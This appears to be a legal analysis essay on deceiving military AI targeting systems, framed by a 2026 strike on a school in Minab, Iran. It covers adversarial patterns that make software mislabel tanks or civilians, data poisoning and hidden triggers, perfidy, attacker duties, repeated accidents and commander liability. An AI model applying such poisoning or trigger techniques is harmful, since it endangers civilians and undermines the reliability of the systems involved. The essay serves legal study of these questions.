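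The Pentagon has those records, but as of early December 2026 there were no reports that it had released its findings. In July CNN said that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The officials who spoke in September said that the full investigation had been nearly complete for months, though they may have meant a different inquiry. In October advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon can avoid that deadline by continuing to call the investigation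 unfinished.

### Ruses, perfidy and three patterns

When an opponent causes an error by deception, the investigator has to ask whether the deception was lawful. Nobody has suggested that Iran tricked a sensor at Minab.

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, which mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of the law of armed conflict. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means making the enemy believe that the law protects someone and intending to betray that belief. Soldiers commit perfidy if they raise a white flag and then open fire on the troops who come to accept their surrender. Article 38 forbids misuse of the red cross and similar emblems, even if nobody gets hurt.

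A pattern that hides a tank is a ruse, like a camouflage net, because the crew only makes the tank harder to find and doesn't claim protection under the law. It is still a ruse if the enemy's software happens to label the tank "bus", at least when the crew didn't choose that label and can't see the enemy's screen.

If a crew paints a red cross on its tank, it misuses the emblem, and if it then kills enemy soldiers who held their fire, it commits perfidy. The law is harder to apply when a computed pattern makes software report "ambulance" while a person sees a tank with strange stripes. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) argues that this is probably not perfidy, because Article 37 is about deceiving a human and a machine only executes its program. He finds the case for perfidy stronger if an operator cancels a strike after seeing the label, because the label has then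 misled a person.

Kwik's reading fits the idea that perfidy betrays someone's trust, but it makes the lawfulness of the pattern depend on whether the enemy has a human reviewer, which the tank crew can't know. It also endangers real ambulances, because armies will program their weapons to ignore the label "ambulance" if tanks often produce it. It would therefore be better to treat deliberately producing a protected label as perfidy when the crew uses it to kill, whether a person or a machine reads the label.

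Someone who hands out bags at a market with a pattern that makes a system take civilians for soldiers, so that an enemy gun turret fires on the shoppers, is attacking civilians. Using such a pattern is neither a ruse nor perfidy, because it takes protection away from other people and claims none for those who made it.

### When a countermeasure is itself an attack

The law defines an attack as an act of violence, and printing a pattern isn't violent. Kwik therefore borrows a test from the law on cyber operations. Many states and lawyers treat a cyber operation as an attack if the person who launches it can foresee that it will cause death, injury or destruction, even though computer code isn't violent either. Kwik applies the same test to patterns and poisoned data, so in his view, whether using them counts as an attack depends mainly on what the person using them knows and wants.

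| Aim of the countermeasure | Is it an attack, in Kwik's view? |
|---|---|
| Make the system fire on its own side | Yes |
| Make the system fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Make the system waste shots on anything else | Yes, if the user can foresee deaths, injuries or damage |
| Make the system err at random | Only if the harm is foreseeable in the circumstances |
| Hide from the system | Hard to call one, unless weakening an enemy's military capacity is enough |

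Anyone whose countermeasure counts as an attack has an attacker's duties. For example, a force that tricks an enemy drone into firing on its own side must verify that the victims are lawful targets, choose a moment when few civilians are near, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If the countermeasure is not an attack, its user must still respect distinction and take constant care to spare civilians, but doesn't have to weigh proportionality.

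The *Oslo Manual*, a set of rules that legal experts published in 2020, is more lenient toward hackers. It holds a hacker responsible as an attacker for deliberately turning a weapon on civilians or deliberately making it indiscriminate. If the hacker merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the weapon's owner keeps the attacker's duties. Kwik would assign those duties to the hacker in both cases. He argues that the owner often can't detect the pattern before the weapon fires, so the person who planted it may be the only one able to protect civilians.

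Foreseeability is easiest to judge for a hidden trigger, because the person who activates it chooses the moment and can check who is nearby. It is harder to judge for data poisoning. Kwik imagines an opponent who makes a system more likely to fire but doesn't know where or when it will be used. He thinks this opponent can't be expected to calculate proportionality for attacks that may never happen, though poisoning the data may still breach the duty of constant care.

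The test can also reward ignorance, because an army that studies its pattern will learn that the pattern makes drones fire at farm vehicles, while an army that never studies it can say it foresaw nothing. Judges could ask what a reasonable force would have found out, but Kwik focuses on what the user actually knew. He accepts that a state of mind is hard to prove and would infer it from technical evidence, such as how precisely the pattern controls the error. Most of that evidence is on the computers of the deceived system's owner, who therefore has another reason to keep good records.

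Kwik mentions false British intelligence reports in the Second World War that led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. If foreseeably diverting fire is an attack, Britain was attacking its own people. William Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, would call such a diversion a "parry", which pushes violence away without choosing a new target, and would leave an attacker's duties with the side that drops the bombs. That seems a better description of the British deception. The planners would still have to consider the people under the new flight path under the duty of constant care.

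Responsibility is easier to assign when an opponent uses camouflage nets. The opponent can foresee that the nets will raise the civilian share of a drone's alerts, but the nets don't add any civilian vehicles to those alerts. More civilians die only if the drone's owner responds by lowering the alert threshold or checking alerts less, and the owner answers for that choice.

Kwik writes about armed forces, but civilians might use such patterns too. Suppose a villager wears a shirt that stops drones from detecting people. If weakening an enemy's military capacity is enough to make something an attack, wearing the shirt could count as one. The villager might even lose legal protection, because civilians lose their immunity from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. That result would be absurd, and the ICRC's 2009 guidance avoids it by counting an act as direct participation only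 if it is meant to help one side and harm the other. Wearing a shirt to stay alive doesn't meet that condition. The case is a good reason to reject the broad definition of attack.

A shirt that hides its wearer from a drone can still harm that person, because software that estimates civilian harm would leave them out of the count. Soldiers may also start wearing it, and the drone's owner may then treat the shirt as suspicious. A family near a military target may therefore be safer if the drone can detect them.

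### Repeated accidents

The side that used the system keeps its own duties even if the opponent becomes an attacker, because enemy violations don't release it from the law. An enemy's use of human shields, for example, doesn't permit a disproportionate attack. The side using the system has to monitor it, make it harder to deceive and intervene when it endangers civilians. Kwik limits these duties to tricks that this side can foresee and identify, so it does not answer for failing to find a pattern that nobody could have known about.

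An error changes what an army can foresee. Kwik develops this point in his later paper for the Asser Institute, using an example in which several platoons' drones kill civilians wearing the same traditional pattern. He calls a failure a genuine accident if it happens despite every feasible precaution, or if nobody could have foreseen it despite proper care. The first death in his example fits this definition. Once units report it, the risk is knowable, and he argues that the spirit of the law requires them to do everything feasible to prevent another.

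His reasoning draws on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a drone has a hidden fault that causes a wrongful attack on one flight in ten. Without the fault, this happens on one flight in 1,000. If the first flight in a new region ends in a wrongful attack, the probability of the fault becomes

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.50

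If the second flight also ends in one, it rises to 99 per cent. The chance of a wrongful attack on the next flight rises from 0.2 per cent at the start to 5 per cent after the first accident and 10 per cent after the second. Safe flights in between would lower these figures. The numbers are invented, but they show why a commander can't keep treating each death as unrelated bad luck.

Although Kwik offers his procedure only as best practice, existing law covers the clearest cases. An army that knows its drone mistakes a certain pattern for a weapon, and can feasibly ground the drone where people wear that pattern, breaches Article 57 if it sends the drone there anyway. Kwik notes that armies have faced criticism for calling errors accidents when the cause was old intelligence or another fault in how they choose targets. If the officials' account of Minab is right, the information that would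 have saved the school had been in an American computer since 2019. A second strike based on an equally old record would be even harder to call an accident.

### States and commanders

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including when they exceed their orders. It can't pass that responsibility to a software company. An injured state has to show a breach, such as a failure to take feasible precautions, but doesn't have to identify which officer was at fault. Lawyers disagree about whether hitting civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake is also a breach. A state that breaks the law must stop and make full reparation for the harm.

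Getting compensation is much harder, because few courts can hear such a claim unless the state concerned consents. States sometimes pay without admitting liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It has announced no compensation for Minab, according to Drop Site's Jeremy Scahill.

To convict a commander, a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt what that commander knew and intended, while the UN mission needed only reasonable grounds to believe that a crime had taken place. Carelessness is not enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, though the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the *Galić* case that recklessness can be. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which many lawyers read as excluding recklessness. Neither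 the United States nor Iran has joined that court.

The American military has taken a narrow view of war crimes. In 2015 one of its gunships destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Central Command disciplined 16 people but said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. On that view, even proof that planners ignored a serious risk at Minab would not make the strike a war crime. American military law can still punish negligence as dereliction of duty, which carries much lighter penalties.

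Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, commanders can also be guilty because of a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it, and did not take feasible steps to stop it. With an autonomous weapon there may be no guilty subordinate, because the soldier who launched it expected it to hit tanks. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal. That would be very difficult after the first unexpected death, but more realistic if the commander had read four reports of the same error and ordered a fifth flight without changing anything.
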